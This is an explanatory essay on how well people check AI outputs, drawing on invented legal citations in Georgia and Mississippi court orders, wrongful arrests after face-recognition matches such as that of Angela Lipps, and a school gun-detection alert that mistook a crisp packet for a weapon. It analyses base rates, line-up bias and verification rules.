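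A large enough improvement in a model always reduces the share of answers that are wrong and get past reviewers, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, because this escape rate can't be higher than the model's error rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of answers and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 4% of answers are wrong and get through. If a new model is wrong on only 1% and reviewers catch half of the errors, 0.5% get through. But checking becomes much less productive, because reviewers go from catching an error in about every six answers to catching one in every 200.

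The effect also makes laboratory results overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Wrong answers made up 57% of the scored figures in Beck's experiment, about 35% of the questions in Shi's and 30% of the answers in Irons's. Few companies would keep a tool that was wrong so often, and reviewers of a good tool see far fewer errors and probably catch a smaller share of them than the participants did. An organisation can measure the share its reviewers catch by secretly adding known errors to the material and removing them after the review. This would also make errors less rare in the material reviewers see.

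### Invented cases in court orders

Citations to nonexistent court cases must have been very rare in legal documents before language models. A model can easily produce one because citations follow a fixed form: the names of the parties, a volume, a page and a year. Scientific references are easy to invent for the same reason. According to Naito, about one in 20 papers accepted after peer review at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

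In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a judge's order that had denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. According to the court's opinion, reproduced in NoticeRegistry's *Payne v. State*, assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie had used AI to write both the state's brief and a proposed order for the judge, and had not verified the cases cited. The order the judge issued contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. The justices suspended Leslie from practising before their court for six months.

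The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Payne's own lawyer told the justices he had not noticed the false citations either. The newspaper says the judge signed the order "as drafted", but Law&Crime reports that the prosecutor's draft had 37 pages and the final order had 33. If those page counts are right, somebody cut or reformatted the order and left the false citations in.

In an earlier Georgia case, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals vacated an order in a divorce case because it relied on nonexistent cases. The trial court had put two of the fictitious cases cited by the husband's lawyer into its order (Freed, 2025). Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated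 Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes another lawyer-drafted order from Georgia, which the appeals court called "regrettable".

In Mississippi, the errors came from a federal judge's own office. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft order, which was then filed publicly by mistake without the office's usual review. The July 2025 order blocked a state law on diversity programmes. It listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it. The state's lawyers objected two days after the order's date. The judge replaced the order with a corrected version, which still cited an appeals court case that does not exist. In October 2026, an appeals court reassigned the case to a different judge.

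### Why nobody looked them up

Anyone who searched a legal database for these cases would have found that they were missing. Their absence would have been conclusive, and it would have been new evidence because the AI had apparently written the citations without consulting any such case. The courts mostly dealt with who was responsible, so the reasons nobody looked are partly guesswork, but the effort of checking explains a good deal.

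A judge who has signed hundreds of lawyers' drafts may never have seen an invented case, so has little reason to expect one. Looking up one case is quick, but a 33-page order can cite many. A false citation also mainly harms someone other than the judge, such as Payne in the Georgia case, who must wait for another ruling.

Each person could also assume that somebody else had checked. A judge relies on the lawyer, who has a professional duty to cite real law. In a partial dissent in Payne's case, one justice argued that an elected district attorney must be able to trust her staff to do their jobs properly. This trust is reasonable at each step, but it can mean that nobody checks. The student pairs in the flight experiments had the same problem, even though they were sitting at the same screen.

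The opposing lawyer has the strongest motive to check an order. In Mississippi this check worked, because the state's lawyers would have known immediately that the order misquoted their law and named the wrong plaintiffs. An invented precedent in a list of genuine ones is much harder to notice, and Payne's lawyer missed several. Even an obvious warning doesn't guarantee a full check. The Mississippi judge's office already knew the draft was unreliable when it issued the corrected order without fully checking it. These cases are known only because somebody eventually looked, and nobody knows how many false citations remain in other orders.

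One response is to make lawyers certify their citations. In July 2026, a judge in Atlanta issued Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs. A certificate gives the lawyer more to lose, but the flight experiments give little reason to expect that telling people to verify will help much. Courts would probably do better to have software search a legal database for every citation.

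Such a search wouldn't catch a citation to a real case that doesn't support the point. The Georgia justices also found citations of this kind, which someone can catch only by reading and understanding the case. These mistakes are more like the errors about emissions rules, of which Beck's participants caught 31%, than like a garbled number.

### When the document is wrong

Looking up a case can be as decisive as digging up a pipe, because the published decision is what the citation refers to. Most documents instead describe something else. An emissions table, for example, contains a company's statement about the gases it released. Beck and colleagues scored their participants against experts' readings of the tables, which was appropriate because the task was to check whether the AI had extracted the right number. Confirming that a table gave 533 tonnes did not establish whether the company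 had emitted that amount.

In Flint, a reviewer could have confirmed that every AI answer matched the city's pipe records and still approved "copper" for many homes with lead pipes. More careful reading can't correct errors in the records themselves. Suppose an AI copies 95% of the emissions figures in a company's documents correctly, and reviewers catch and correct 90% of its mistakes. Then 99.5% of the final figures match the documents. If one document figure in ten is wrong, only about 90% of the final figures are true, and flawless reviewers would raise that by less than half a percentage point. To improve accuracy further, someone would have to check the actual emissions, for instance by measuring how much fuel the company burns.

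## Arrests based on face-recognition matches

Detectives usually check a face-recognition match by comparing photographs. Even a careful comparison can only show that the matched person looks like the suspect, which is why the software picked them. To find out whether that person committed the crime, detectives need other evidence, such as where the person was that day.

In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail before ordinary bank records freed her.

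### How a face search works

A face-recognition search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person. Software converts the face into a list of numbers, designed so that two photos of the same person give similar lists. It compares this list with those for all the faces in a database, which may contain mugshots, driving-licence photos or pictures from social media, and ranks the most similar faces. An examiner reviews these candidates and may pass one on to a detective, usually with a warning that the result is only a lead. Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photos, many taken from social media, gave the same warning in A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026): "It generates leads, it does not make identifications."

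A search can return hundreds of candidates, according to a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union to Maryland police (ACLU, 2026). If the offender isn't in the database, all of them are innocent. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger in a million for the person in the probe image. A search of ten million photos would produce about 10 false matches, and a search of a billion about 1,000. A bigger database is more likely to include the offender, but it also includes more strangers who closely resemble the offender, and these are the hardest for an examiner to reject.

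Blur, shadow and an awkward camera angle make errors more likely. With at least some software, the error rate also depends on the subject's race. The ACLU cites US government tests from several years ago in which false matches were up to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces.

### What the Fargo detective compared

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, ran the photo from a fake card through Clearview. It returned Lipps as a possible match, and the West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo detectives.

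The image used in the face-recognition search was the photo on a fake card, and nobody had searched for the face of the woman at the bank counter. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, says his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos. Zibolski pointed out that the photo on a fake card might not show the person using it. Even a perfect match would only have shown whose face was on the card. West Fargo's police, who had the same match, decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

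A Fargo detective then looked at Lipps's social media accounts and her Tennessee driving licence. According to InForum's *AI error jails innocent grandmother for months in Fargo fraud case* (2026), the detective wrote that she appeared to be the suspect, based on her facial features, body type and hair. Lipps disputes the resemblance, and her lawsuit lists differences in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Build and tattoos are particularly useful for checking a match because a face search doesn't use them.

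The police knew that Lipps lived in Tennessee, but her lawyers found no sign that anyone had checked whether she had traveled to North Dakota. The Fargo police did not speak to her until she had been in jail for five months. Zibolski told CNN that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI", but Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* that it is unclear what other evidence tied her to the fraud.

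Zibolski defended the arrest in March 2026 by pointing out that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation and a judge had signed the warrant (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). But if the file contained only a match and a detective's opinion of some photographs, neither of them had any stronger evidence to consider. The extradition process in Tennessee couldn't expose the mistake either. Jay Greenwood, Lipps's public defender in Fargo, explains in The Civil Rights Lawyer's video interview *Cops Use AI to Jail Innocent Grandmother for 6 MONTHS* that the only issue at that stage is whether the prisoner is the person North Dakota wants. Lipps was that person because the warrant named her.

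### The records that cleared her

Greenwood first met Lipps in November, about ten days after her first court appearance in Fargo, and asked whether she had been buying things at the time of the fraud. Lipps's family sent Greenwood her bank records within a week or two. Around the time the police believed she was in Fargo, she was more than 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, depositing Social Security cheques, buying cigarettes at a petrol station and paying for a pizza.

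Someone else could have been using Lipps's bank card, so Greenwood also looked at its activity in the two months before the fraud. The purchases and deposits followed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that another person was using the card. He emailed the prosecutor's office around 1 December, got no reply, and tried again about ten days later. A detective and a prosecutor interviewed Lipps on 19 December, and the case ended within five days.

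The authorities have not formally cleared Lipps. The dismissal allows prosecutors to charge her again, and the police were still calling the investigation active in 2026. They did not send the surveillance photos to a state intelligence centre until March of that year, and the centre returned other possible suspects. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. Fargo's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

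### How long Lipps was in jail

News reports give Lipps's time in jail as five months, nearly six months or six months. The marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she left the jail in Fargo on 24 December. That is 163 days, or five months and ten days, of which she spent 108 days in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota. The police timeline that Coen reproduces gives her release date as 23 December, but according to Sottile, officials agreed to drop the charges that day and Lipps got out the next day.

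The reason for her long stay in Tennessee is less certain. Her own lawsuit refers to alleged probation violations, unrelated to the fraud, that the authorities there had to resolve first. Greenwood says she was fighting extradition. Both could be true, so although the false match led to the arrest, it may not explain all 108 days. In North Dakota, she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond.

Fargo's police say they didn't know until 5 December that Lipps was in custody. But Kramer reports in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that an email notified six Fargo detectives of her arrest in July. If they read it, they had nearly five months to ask her where she had been.

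### Three more arrests

Kimberlee Williams was living in Oklahoma when a woman withdrew about $17,000 from a bank in Potomac, Maryland, in December 2019. The bank's investigator shared pictures of the woman on an online network for police and corporate investigators. A person who is still unidentified ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. According to the ACLU, which represents Williams, a Maryland detective wrote that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and wanted "a separate verification". Nobody appears to have done one. Another detective compared the surveillance pictures with Williams's old arrest photos and applied for charges without mentioning face recognition.

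The police already had a criminal record showing that Williams had a job in Oklahoma and no previous contact with Maryland. Her Facebook posts also showed that she was in Oklahoma. The Daily Record's *That wasn't me* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post article, describes her police interview in July 2021, when she offered to take a polygraph test and name relatives who could give her an alibi. An officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you." She spent almost six months in jail.

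New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a man exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, write that police arrested Williams even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. His phone's location data, which detectives could have sought before the arrest, also put him about 12 miles away.

In January 2026, Thames Valley Police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a face search matched him with the burglar. Officers arrested him at his home without first establishing where he had been at the time of the burglary.

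### Why a line-up built from a match is weak evidence

Police often confirm a match by showing a witness the matched person's photo among five others. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups, which look like new evidence because the witness saw the offender in person.

A line-up is supposed to make an innocent suspect no more likely to be picked than anyone else in it. If police found the suspect through, say, a fingerprint or a stolen phone, an innocent suspect has no particular reason to look like the offender, and a witness who guesses will usually pick one of the other photos. A face search removes this protection because it selects the innocent person from millions for their resemblance to the offender. The police then place that person beside five people who probably look less like the offender, and the witness may pick the innocent person because of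 the same resemblance that produced the false match.

An example with invented numbers shows how much resemblance matters. Suppose police have 100 suspects, of whom 20 are guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. Witnesses pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if the suspect's resemblance to the culprit is ordinary, and 40% of the time if a face search chose the suspect for that resemblance. Witnesses would then pick 12 guilty suspects in either case, along with 8 innocent suspects in the first case and 32 in the second.

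| How police found the suspects | Guilty suspects picked, out of 20 | Innocent suspects picked, out of 80 | Picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to looks | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Face search | 12 | 32 | 27% |

Before the line-up, 20% of the suspects were guilty. When a witness picks the suspect, the chance of guilt rises to 60% for an ordinary suspect but only to 27% for one found by a face search. The two picks would look the same to a jury, or to a judge who doesn't know about the search.

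The share of correct matches may also be much lower than 20%. According to the headline of a 2020 news story cited in a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), Detroit's police chief put the software's misidentification rate at 96%. If only four in 100 suspects were guilty, a pick from the face-search line-up would be right about 6% of the time.

Some photo line-ups don't involve an eyewitness. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) describes one that Detroit police used against Robert Williams, whom they arrested in January 2020 over a theft from a shop. Police showed the photos to a security consultant for the shop, who had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same grainy video as the police. The consultant compared the photos with a still from that video, which was the same evidence the software had used. According to the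 complaint, officers had told the consultant beforehand that their lead came from face recognition.

Eric Rice, one of Lipps's lawyers, told A&E that Fargo's police should have tested their lead with a photo line-up. But a line-up might have made things worse for Lipps. If a bank teller had picked her, the police would have had an apparent eyewitness, and her bank records might have seemed less persuasive.

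### Evidence of where the person was

Location evidence, such as a record of where a suspect bought a pizza, is useful for checking a face-recognition match because its errors are unrelated to the resemblance that misled the software. A bank statement is a document and, like the pipe records in Flint, could be wrong about what happened. But it contains traces of a person's movements that the bank recorded for its own purposes, so using it to test an alibi is close to a physical check. If the petrol station had video of Lipps buying her cigarettes, the police could have seen for themselves where she was.

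Alibi records can mislead in different ways. A relative can borrow a bank card, and a suspect can leave a phone at home to create an alibi. An employer's timesheet may show scheduled hours rather than hours worked. When several records agree, the suspect is much more likely to be innocent, because someone faking an alibi would have had to arrange all of them.

Location evidence is more useful for clearing people than for convicting them. Someone who was 1,200 miles away can't have been at the bank counter, but being in Fargo that day doesn't prove guilt, since many innocent people were there too. Location evidence therefore suits testing a face match, where the main danger is that the match is an innocent stranger. Michael King, a face-recognition researcher at Florida Institute of Technology, told the Post that officers should actively look for evidence that they have the wrong person.

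Yu and Wessler list 14 Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a false match, and name four who were accused of crimes far from where they lived. For those four, a detective could have started by checking whether the suspect had been in the state where the crime happened. For a suspect who lives nearby, records have to show where they were at the hour of the crime, and someone who was alone at home and pays in cash may have no such records. Police then need physical evidence from the crime itself. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else.

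Police have some reasons not to check an alibi before an arrest. A guilty suspect who gets a call from a detective may run or destroy evidence, and phone location history generally requires a warrant. These reasons were weaker in Lipps's case. The detective could have sought her bank records without alerting her, and the fraud was already at least a month old when the file went to prosecutors on 2 June. Once she was in jail, police could have asked her for an alibi without risking that she would run or destroy evidence.

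### How often matches lead to the wrong person

Police argue that face recognition gives them somewhere to start when all they have is a picture. King, who wants stricter checks, also calls it an invaluable tool. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, reported in The New York Times in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 searches the year before, which produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests.

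About one search in four gave detectives a possible match, and a little over half of those cases led to an arrest. The searches produced a substantial number of leads, some in cases that might otherwise have stalled. But an arrest doesn't establish that the match was right, as Lipps's case shows, and O'Neill didn't say how many of the 998 arrests ended in a conviction. Without a reference standard for these matches, nobody can calculate a hit rate.

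If 1% of those arrests had been of the wrong person, New York alone would have had about 10 mistaken arrests in one year. Yu and Wessler count 14 nationwide between 2019 and 2025. Either fewer than 1% of such arrests are mistakes, or most of the mistakes never become public.

Many people arrested because of a face search may never learn that one was used. Kimberlee Williams found out only years after her arrest. A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found that police often don't tell defendants or their lawyers about face searches, according to The Daily Record. It also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. This finding shows that departments skipped the check, but it doesn't measure how often they arrested the wrong person, since some of those arrested were presumably guilty.

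### Rules that require independent evidence

Many police departments already had a rule against treating a match as an identification. But almost any further step may satisfy such a rule. A detective who compares two photos or shows a witness six can say that the arrest wasn't based on the software alone.

Detroit closed much of this gap in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. They need independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up. This order is sensible because evidence that the suspect was near the scene makes a witness's pick more likely to be right, and a suspect with a good alibi is never put in a line-up. The city also agreed to review cases going back to 2017 in which officers had used the technology to get a warrant.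 Indiana has since enacted a similar protection.

Fargo adopted its own rules on 25 March 2026, the day after Zibolski's apology. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers may not use another police force's system, and must record how many leads a search produced and what else they did to identify the person. A supervisor must confirm that there is independent evidence before the case goes to a prosecutor. This should work better than a reminder to verify, because a second person has to see the evidence. An on-screen reminder had no effect in the flight experiments.

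The policy's examples of additional checks include reviewing a suspect's open social media accounts, alongside interviews, phone data and bank records. The detective had already reviewed Lipps's accounts in her case. Officers who search an account for photos from the day of the crime may find an alibi, as they could have with Kimberlee Williams, but if they only look at the suspect's face again, they are repeating the software's comparison.

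### Would two people have caught these errors?

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that identify people from a distance by comparing them with a database, including searches of recorded footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control or asylum from this requirement as disproportionate, so a government could exempt the police altogether. Another article forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a search of recorded footage. The two-person rule was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed it to 2 December 2027.

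Article 14(5) doesn't specify what the two people have to look at. In Kimberlee Williams's case, at least four people accepted the match: the bank's investigator and officers in three Maryland police departments. The bank told only one of the departments about the face search. It told the other two that somebody had "recognized" her, so officers there may not have been deferring to a computer. They had the same pictures, knew that someone had already named her, and reached the same wrong conclusion.

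This doesn't prove that a second examiner is useless, because the known cases are only those in which every check failed. When an examiner rejects a false match, nobody is wrongfully arrested and the case never makes the news. Better examiners might also have done better with the same photographs. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, compared the pictures of Williams and the woman in the bank for the Post and saw differences in their noses, eyes and moles. He said, "These are very clearly different people." Wells already knew that the police had made a mistake, which makes differences easier to find, but two trained examiners who had never heard Williams's name might well have rejected the match.

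They might also have rejected Trevis Williams if they had compared his height and weight with the suspect's. They might have rejected Porcha Woodruff too, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in 2023. But they would have needed information about the whole person, because two examiners who saw only the faces could both miss an eight-inch difference in height. A second checker helps much less when both look at the same thing, as with the two-person crews in the flight simulator.

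Whether examiners could have caught the mistake in Lipps's case depends on which photographs they received. They might have noticed the differences in build and tattoos that she describes if they had the surveillance pictures. With the picture from the fake card, they could have correctly agreed that it looked like Lipps without learning who was at the counter. One person with her bank records could have cleared her before the marshals came.

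## Gun alerts from school cameras

A school that gets a gun alert may have only minutes to check it, while detectives who act on a face match usually have days or weeks to look for an alibi. Whoever goes to look could also meet an armed attacker. On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed and searched teenagers outside Kenwood High School because an AI system had mistaken one boy's bag of crisps for a gun. School safety staff had looked at the alert and cancelled it about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

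Gun Detect, a system from the Virginia company Omnilert, searches footage from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert's staff review alerts that meet a set threshold before passing them to the school. Baltimore County's schools introduced the system in 2023. The Baltimore Banner reports that the system searched images from 9,500 cameras under a three-year, $2.6 million contract.

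### From the alert to the search

Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline eight days after the incident:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert for review.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a school safety facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so that officer called the local police station.
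- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Taki Allen, who was 16, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. He told Griffin (2025) that he had finished them and put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police came. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the students' version from their lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards four boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said when they found no weapons.

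### Findings, allegations and replies

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025. According to the Banner, the office found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the message cancelling the alert, and the principal noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds. District officials said they had trained principals in person, but the office couldn't confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records.

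The watchdog also found that the software had reacted not just to the bag but to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson told the Banner that the lighting on the bag had made it look like a gun, which could also be true.

WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the watchdog found no evidence of racial bias. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. One reason the watchdog gave, according to the Banner, is that the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't take race into account. That is weak evidence, because such software can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Counts of false alerts by race would be a better test, but they wouldn't show whether the principal would have called the police about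 white students, which the grandfather also asked.

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, alleges that the system gave a 90% probability of a gun and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts. According to the group's case summary, *Omnilert*, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the alert without checking that it was still active. The students accuse the police of an unlawful search, school officials of inadequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

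Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. This defends the software better than it defends the company, because the people providing Omnilert's monitoring service had passed the picture on. Matthews reports that the district allocated $560,000 a year for that service. District officials also said at first that the system had worked as intended, and later that the watchdog's report "affirms" their account. They accepted the report's recommendations and retrained school administrators.

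### Who checked, and who heard the answer

| Checker | What they could see | Verdict | Did it reach the officers before the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewers | Camera images | Possible gun | Indirectly, through the principal |
| Three safety officials | The images in the alert | No gun, alert cancelled | No |
| Principal | Video and an enlarged picture on a phone | Reported the alert | Yes, through the resource officer |
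| School resource officer | The principal's report and, allegedly, a screenshot | Called the police station | Yes |
| Responding officers | The students and their belongings | No gun | This was the search |

Everyone who checked the alert before the police arrived either reviewed the camera footage or relied on someone else's review of it. The three safety officials reached the right answer this way in about two minutes. Omnilert's reviewers had not reached it, although their job may have been to pass on anything that might be a gun and let the district decide.

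The report also became more alarming as people passed it on. It began as a picture that might show a gun, and three officials had decided that it did not. But the first officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. That description left out the software and the doubt about whether there was a gun, so an officer who heard only those words would have had little reason to ask whether anybody had checked the picture.

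### Authority to stop a response

Cancelling an alert meant that the safety staff would take no further action, but anyone else could still act on it. The Banner reports that 15 people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Staff outside the safety office were supposed to receive alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed, and administrators were supposed to work with the safety office during an incident. According to the watchdog, the principal tried to reach the safety staff and reported the alert without knowing that they had cancelled it.

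With this arrangement, each extra recipient makes a needless police response more likely. If each of 15 people wrongly reported one cancelled alert in 10,000, the police would get about four or five needless calls over 3,000 cancelled alerts. The watchdog therefore recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. It also wanted everyone to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that they would all see alerts in the same format. It called for training twice a year.

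The Lawyers' Committee also proposes changes for the police. Cancellations would appear automatically in the dispatch system, dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers, and officers would learn that the call came from an AI alert. These changes look more useful than further training because they would work even if a frightened principal missed a text message. They would also address the district's loss of control over an alert once the police are involved, a problem the watchdog identified.

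Giving the safety staff a complete veto would be risky, because they will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun. The Lawyers' Committee would require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, which could delay the response to a real attack by minutes. It would be safer to make an exception for new evidence. A principal who sees a gun through the window should call the police whatever the app shows. If the only evidence is the picture from the cancelled alert, the principal should speak to the people who cancelled it.

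### How often an alert means a gun

According to the watchdog's figures, which Matthews reports, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that then went to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. By these figures, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the district, and fewer than four required a call to the police.

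The lawsuit cites the same investigation to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false. This goes further than the watchdog did, because some of the alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. However, fewer than 1% of alerts needed the police, which is the important figure for someone deciding whether to send armed officers.

That is hard to reconcile with a 90% probability of a gun. If the district's alerts typically had such scores, the scores overstated the chance that police were needed at least 90-fold. The score may only measure how closely an object in a picture resembles a gun, and not reflect how rarely students carry guns in view of a camera.

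As with scans for a rare cancer, rarity makes most flags false even if the software seldom errs. Suppose it examines one image a second from each of 9,500 cameras for ten hours a day. That is 342 million images, and an error rate of one in a million would produce 342 false flags every day. If reviewers removed 96% of them, the district would still get about 14 false alerts a day, or roughly 5,000 over two school years. (All the inputs except the number of cameras and the 96% are invented, but the Banner does report that staff received thousands of alerts.)

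A gun is much less likely once safety staff have cancelled an alert. Suppose that 1% of the alerts reaching the district show a real gun, and that staff cancel 95% of the harmless alerts and 5% of the real ones. Of every 100,000 alerts, they would cancel 94,050 harmless ones and 50 real ones. The chance that a cancelled alert showed a real gun would be about one in 1,900, compared with one in 100 for all alerts reaching the district.

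Whether to send armed police depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as it did for pilots deciding whether to obey a fire alarm. A district that considers ignoring a real gun 100 times as bad as an armed search of innocent students could reasonably send officers when the chance of a gun is 1%. To justify sending them after a cancelled alert, it would have to consider ignoring a real gun about 1,900 times as bad as such a search.

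### The danger of an armed search

The officers at Kenwood searched the students' pockets and bags and established conclusively that there was no gun. But a physical check like this can harm what it examines. A mistaken dig in Flint wasted money and left a hole to fill, and at Kenwood armed officers surrounded four teenagers.

The danger arises partly because officers who believe that someone is armed may read an ordinary movement as an attempt to shoot. Allen said he had the crisp packet in his pocket. Reaching for it would have been the quickest way to prove his innocence, but it could have looked like drawing a gun. Running away in fear could have been just as dangerous. According to the complaint, one officer told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

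Nobody fired a shot, and the students had no reported physical injuries, but the harm continued after the police left. In November 2025, Allen's grandfather told the Banner that the boy was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting. A district that treats a false alarm as harmless because the search found nothing will order too many searches.

### Safer ways to get new evidence

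Staff could first have looked at more video. The principal reported the alert 13 minutes after Omnilert issued it, and any camera that still had the students in view would have kept recording them during that time. Earlier footage might have shown Allen eating from the bag. A second camera could also help, because an object that looks like a gun barrel from one side may be obviously flat from another.

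The minutes spent checking an alert matter if the gun is real, because the student may walk out of view or start shooting while someone searches for a better angle. A camera also doesn't show what is in a pocket, so a clear picture of a bag of crisps doesn't prove that its owner is unarmed. Staff can avoid much of the delay by calling the police if the first picture looks convincing and watching the cameras while officers are on their way, provided they can tell the officers what they see before the officers get out of their cars.

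Someone at the scene may already know what the object is. According to the complaint, the football coach had given each of the boys the Doritos after practice. Phoning the coach would have endangered nobody and might have explained the object in the picture, although the coach could not have known what else was in the boys' bags.

Sending a staff member to the students would probably have settled the matter in seconds. This is much gentler on innocent students than an armed search, but if one of them has a gun, an unarmed adult may get shot or provoke an attack. Sending someone unarmed would be reckless when the picture clearly shows a rifle, but it is easier to defend after three officials have judged the picture harmless, especially if the adult knows the students and can talk to them from a distance.

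If nobody is shooting or threatening anyone, police can also watch from behind cover and speak to the students before surrounding them, though they would be slower to stop an attack that began in those moments. This is another reason to tell officers whether the report came from a cancelled computer alert or a teacher who has seen a gun, since the two call for different approaches.

A lockdown gives people time to check an alert without sending armed officers straight at a particular student. In December 2025, a Florida school locked down after an AI system mistook a clarinet for a gun. Locked doors would have given students some protection from a real attacker, but lockdowns also frighten people. A lockdown doesn't show whether the object is a gun, so someone still has to check it.

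### Guns found and guns missed

Supporters of these systems can cite *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), which reports that an AI detection system in one district identified six real firearms. If even one of those guns belonged to someone planning an attack, an early warning could have saved lives. A district might accept many false alerts to get that warning, as long as staff resolved them safely. Nobody can watch thousands of camera feeds continuously, so software may be the only way to notice a gun on most of them.

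The count of six guns found doesn't include false alerts or guns that the system missed. It also doesn't show how many of the six someone would have noticed anyway. The Kansas City Defender reports that Omnilert holds a designation under the SAFETY Act, a federal law that limits companies' liability for approved anti-terrorism products. The designation may reassure a school board, but the board can't tell from it how many false alerts to expect.

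Human review does not help when the software misses a gun, which can happen even with good software if a camera is in the wrong place. In January 2025, a 17-year-old fatally shot a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert's system. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. According to Matthews, the student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit the system. No court has established these claims.

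Better public data would help schools choose. Maryland has begun a two-year study of ways to detect deadly weapons in middle and high schools and report them quickly to police. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) says that published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools, which state law protects. Parents at Kenwood are therefore unlikely to learn from the study how often their school's alerts are wrong.

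A Pennsylvania school has stopped using a different kind of detector, which looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system, Wi-AI, kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons during a pilot at Hempfield Area High School. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was not near that. The head of CurvePoint, which makes Wi-AI, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The district will get its money back.

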